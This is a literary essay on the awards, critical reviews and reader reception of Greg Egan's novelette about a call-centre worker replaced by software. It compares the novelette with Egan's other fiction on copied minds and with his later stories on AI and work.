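Egan's story was a finalist for the 2018 Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award, which a jury gives to the year's best short science fiction. Locus' *2018 Campbell and Sturgeon Awards Winners* (2018) lists it as one of ten finalists that lost to Charlie Jane Anders's "Don't Press Charges and I Won't Sue", in which the state confines a transgender woman to "cure" her. Two of the other finalists have likeable robots as heroes. In Suzanne Palmer's "The Secret Life of Bots", an ageing ship's robot helps to stop an alien attack, and in Vina Jie-Min Prasad's "Fandom for Robots", a robot from the 1950s writes fan fiction. The closest equivalents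 to these robots in the opening of Egan's story are an elevator that won't take Dan upstairs and possibly Ms. Bayer.

This was Egan's fifth Sturgeon nomination without a win, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Greg Egan*. His best result is third place, for "Singleton" (2002).

Readers of *Asimov's* gave their novelette prize to another Palmer story, "Books of the Risen Sea". Egan's story was among the four other finalists in Locus' *2017 Analog AnLab and Asimov’s Readers’ Awards*. Science Fiction Awards Database's *Asimovs Reader Poll 2018* lists it fourth of the five. The order isn't alphabetical, so it may reflect the votes, but the list doesn't include placings.

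The Locus Awards also depend on readers' votes, but the magazine's editors and reviewers first publish a list of recommended reading. Locus (2018) recommended about 40 novelettes, including both that Egan published in 2017. Only one other novelette on the list came from *Asimov's*, and it wasn't Palmer's prizewinner. The voters were less keen on Egan's story than the critics were, and it missed the top ten listed in the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2018*. The story's page on the book site Author Wars lists a nomination in this poll but no placing.

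Horton's enthusiasm was also limited. Horton (2018), in *2018 Hugo Recommendations*, included the story among more than 40 novelettes he had considered for the Hugo Awards, but not in his top six or among the four he described as on the verge.

Egan's other novelette of that year, "Uncanny Valley", did better. It won Japan's Seiun Award for a translated story in 2020 and was nominated for a British Science Fiction Association award, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Greg Egan Chronology*. Three annual anthologies reprinted it, including one edited by Dozois, who had praised "The Discrete Charm of the Turing Machine" in his column but chose "Uncanny Valley" for his book.

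### The critics

Dozois, who had edited *Asimov's* for almost twenty years, thought the issue was strong and put Egan's story among its three best. Horton recommended only two of the issue's thirteen stories, Egan's and Nick Wolven's "Confessions of a Con Girl".

Horton also thought that Egan's conclusion "resonates with today's economy". He wrote this for the January 2018 issue of *Locus* and doesn't explain the remark. American unemployment was about as low then as it is now, so he was more likely referring to people's fear of losing their jobs to machines than to machines already putting most people out of work.

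The critics disagreed about the opening. Fraser, at SF Magazines, thought the story had "a cracking start" and found several later passages as witty as Dan's dismissal. Lesley found the opening "a bit disorienting", though she thought the story soon settled down. Both reactions make sense, because the story begins in the middle of a sales call by a man with a software-generated face, which is funny but a lot to take in at once.

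Lesley describes the pace as steady rather than quick. She thinks the story's main virtue is that it explores a large subject through a few people. She borrows policy makers' image of a "primordial soup" of solutions to a problem, and says that Egan shows the soup before anyone has lifted the answers out. This helps explain the pace, because the characters don't know what will work and the reader has to spend some time watching them try things that fail.

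The story received a fair amount of attention for a magazine novelette. Fraser lists other reviews by Greg Hullender and Eric Wong at Rocket Stack Rank, Sam Tomaino at SF Revu and Stephanie Wexler at Tangent Online. Scholars seem to have written little about it. The main academic book on Egan, by Karen Burnham, came out in 2014, three years before the story.

### Readers after ChatGPT

The story found more readers when Egan put it first in his 2020 collection, *Instantiation*. On Goodreads, 824 people have rated the book, and 77% gave it four or five stars. Several reviewers single out this story as a favourite.

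Readers' comments also show how the story's subject came closer to everyday life. In May 2020 a reader named Janelle treated it as a question about the future, "what happens when AI and robots take all the jobs?" In March 2021 Richard S. was reminded of having to arrange the delivery of an oven he had bought with "Jenny the Chatbot", which he found incredibly annoying. In February 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, another reader described the story as "disturbingly too-close-to-home". In January 2025 a reader named H. found it "very topical".

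These few readers had chosen to read Greg Egan, so their reactions are weak evidence of what the wider public thought. Richard S. had also noticed the story's relevance well before ChatGPT, but he used a delivery chatbot as his comparison, and readers a few years later no longer seemed to need a comparison.

Matt Hodson complained in April 2020 that Egan's stories from 25 to 30 years earlier were "more visionary" than the ones in this book. That is fair enough, since a man losing a call centre job is a much smaller idea than a mind moving into a computer. But the story's closeness to the present is why readers could recognise their own lives in it so soon.

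### Copying people for profit

Egan's reputation rests on fiction with larger ideas than this story's. In *Permutation City* (1994), people make copies of themselves that live inside computers. Shalizi, in a piece of the same title, calls it a gripping novel about abstract computation, consciousness and "the constitution of all possible worlds". In *Diaspora* (1997), uploaded minds and AIs explore universes with extra dimensions. Next to these novels, Dan's story looks like the work of a different writer, because it deals with ordinary office software and a family worrying about money.

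The difference is smaller than it looks, because Egan has written about copying people since the start of his career. "Learning to Be Me" (1990) describes something much like skill copying. As Publishers Weekly's *The Best of Greg Egan* (2019) explains, people in the story carry a device in their heads that learns from the brain and eventually replaces it, which makes them practically immortal.

But the characters in "Learning to Be Me" accept the device because they want to go on living, and the horror comes from not knowing whether the brain or the device is the real person. *Russell Letson Reviews The Best of Greg Egan by Greg Egan* quotes the narrator as "weeping and trembling, terrified and desperately lonely". Dan knows who he is, and his trouble is that his employer no longer needs him.

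The novel *Zendegi* (2010) comes closer to Dan's situation, because a business does the copying. It is set largely in a near-future Iran, where Nasim, a programmer, works on a virtual reality platform. She develops "side-loading", which uses scans of a person's brain activity to train software to respond as that brain does. Her company uses it to copy a star footballer's skills so that fans can play alongside him in a game. The copy doesn't threaten his career, since people still want to watch the real man. Dan doesn't have that protection, because the debtors he calls have never heard of him.

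A more painful case in *Zendegi* is that of Martin, a terminally ill widower who asks Nasim for a copy of himself that could help raise his young son inside the virtual world. A copy capable of being a father may also be able to suffer, and it would have no life outside that job. Thriftocracy could avoid this problem by copying Dan's skills from recorded calls, without using any data from his brain.

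In the sequence "Bit Players" (2014), "3-adica" (2018) and "Instantiation" (2019), a low-budget games company makes people to work for it. It combines old brain scans of many dead people into new characters, who fill out the background of its games. They are conscious and have general knowledge of the world, but no memories of a life of their own and no legal rights. The heroine, Sagreda, wakes up in a world where gravity pulls sideways. She soon realises that its physics can't be consistent, so it must be a badly made game.

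Sagreda and her friends escape by finding faults in the software. In "3-adica" they are stuck in a Victorian London full of vampires, where they have to steal a particular oil colour from a vampire's mansion to set off a graphics error that lets them move to another game. In "Instantiation" the company is running out of money, and they have to get away before it shuts down. They need to trick a customer whose equipment has a known flaw.

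Both Sagreda and Dan suffer because a company wants to save money and can tolerate mediocre results. Sagreda is a copy, and the company wrongs only her, since the people whose brains were used to make her are dead and lose nothing. Dan is the person being copied, and he is the victim in his story, where nothing suggests that the software doing his job has feelings. Sagreda could also die if her company goes bankrupt, whereas Dan loses his job while Thriftocracy stays in business.

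Sagreda's story also has the more exciting plot. Dan comes round to the idea of learning to code to hurt his enemy, and Sagreda's friends do something like this. They have an advantage over him because their world runs on a single company's software, which they can experiment on until it breaks, while Dan would first have to find out whose software was running his life.

"Uncanny Valley" is the best comparison, because Egan published it only a few months before Dan's story. Adam is a robot with most of the memories of a famous scriptwriter who has died. He has to find out why the memories have gaps. He also worries that he can't write well enough to replace the original, while Dan suspects that a copy was good enough to replace him.

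Egan himself may consider Dan's story peripheral to his work. In 2019 he chose twenty stories for *The Best of Greg Egan* and left this one out, probably because it doesn't fit the book's main theme. In his afterword, which Letson quotes, Egan sees most of the selection as being about what happens when people can manipulate "the substrate underlying our values, our memories, and our identities", whereas Dan loses his living without anyone altering his brain. Egan can't have been saving the story for *Instantiation*, because five of the other stories in that book, including "Uncanny Valley" and all three about Sagreda, are in both collections.

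The story fits better with Egan's other work of the 2010s. "Zero for Conduct" (2013) is about an Afghan schoolgirl in Iran who invents a room-temperature superconductor, a material that carries electricity without loss, and must then find the money for a patent. In "Shadow Flock" (2014), criminals force a drone programmer to use her skills in a robbery. One Goodreads reader names economic insecurity at a time of technological progress as one of the two main themes of *Instantiation*, along with identity.

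### Ideas and characters

The usual complaint about Egan is that his ideas are better than his characters. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg*, his earlier works "tended to privilege exposition of a concept over characterization", while later stories such as "Oceanic" (1998) and "Oracle" (2000) succeed at both.

Many readers agree that Egan has improved. Antti Värtö, on the Goodreads page for *Instantiation*, is pleased that he "has obviously spent some time learning how to write characters", and thinks most of his newer stories depend on them. But Richard S. finds the characters in Dan's story rather weak and undeveloped, though not shallow. A third reader, who prefers Egan's early collection *Axiomatic* (1995), calls most of the people in *Instantiation* "fairly flat".

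The story offers evidence for both sides. The dismissal scene works because of Dan himself, who tries to spare his colleagues embarrassment and remembers having no sympathy for a man in the same position. Egan didn't need either detail to explain automation, but the scene would have been much worse without them. The people Dan meets later are closer to the old method, since together they cover the possible responses to losing a job rather neatly.

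The rest of Egan's career doesn't quite fit a simple story of improvement either. SF Encyclopedia's own entry praises "Learning to Be Me" (1990) for fitting its ideas into the story of an ordinary life, and describes the later *Schild's Ladder* (2002) as almost abstract. Egan seems to have long been able to write convincing characters, and to do so when the idea needs them. A story about unemployment needs a believable family, which a story about an alternative physics can do without.

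### Has Egan returned to AI and work?

Two stories from late 2025 deal with related subjects. In "Understudies", published in *Clarkesworld* in October, students can get devices called Cyranos, presumably after Cyrano de Bergerac, who supplied another man with clever words. Vince gets one and Jamie refuses. They end up on different teams in a mathematics contest meant to settle whether people with the devices are any good or just cheating.

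One reviewer, in *understudies by greg egan* (2025), calls this "basically a 1:1 analogy" for what AI could do to the job market, and thinks the story connects it to economic inequality. The analogy is good, but Vince's skills pass from a machine to a person, whereas Dan's pass from a person to a machine. Jamie's problem is therefore closer to that of a worker whose colleagues all use AI than to Dan's. The title "Understudies" would suit either story, since an understudy learns someone else's part to step in for them.

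As fiction, "Understudies" was received less warmly than Dan's story. The same reviewer enjoyed it without following half of the mathematics, but didn't think it reached Egan's usual standard. Rothman, in *Clarkesworld #229, October 2025*, called it a misfire because most of it consists of students solving problems in minute detail, so the old complaint about Egan still applies to this story at least.

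"Spare Parts for the Mind", in the November/December 2025 issue of *Asimov's*, also involves household worries. Gordon, a game inventor, receives brain implants that reverse the memory loss of Alzheimer's disease. According to Silverwolf in *Asimov's, November/December 2025*, the implants also make him say inappropriate things in public, so he undergoes an experimental procedure to control his impulses. The treatment is extremely expensive, and his family is already deep in debt.

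Gordon does try to return to his profession, but he left it because of illness, and AI may let him go back. His difficulty is with other people, because healthy customers have begun to buy similar implants and much of the public doesn't feel safe around anyone whose brain is partly under AI control, according to *Spare Parts For The Mind by Greg Egan* (2026). So although Gordon has money troubles like Dan's, the story isn't about machines taking jobs.

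Egan makes one blunt remark about AI on his website, *Greg Egan's Home Page*, last revised on 11 April 2026. He asks people not to send him requests for interviews, or for feedback on various kinds of writing, including "slabs of text disgorged by chatbots". The remark has nothing to do with unemployment, and he published Dan's story five years before ChatGPT came out.
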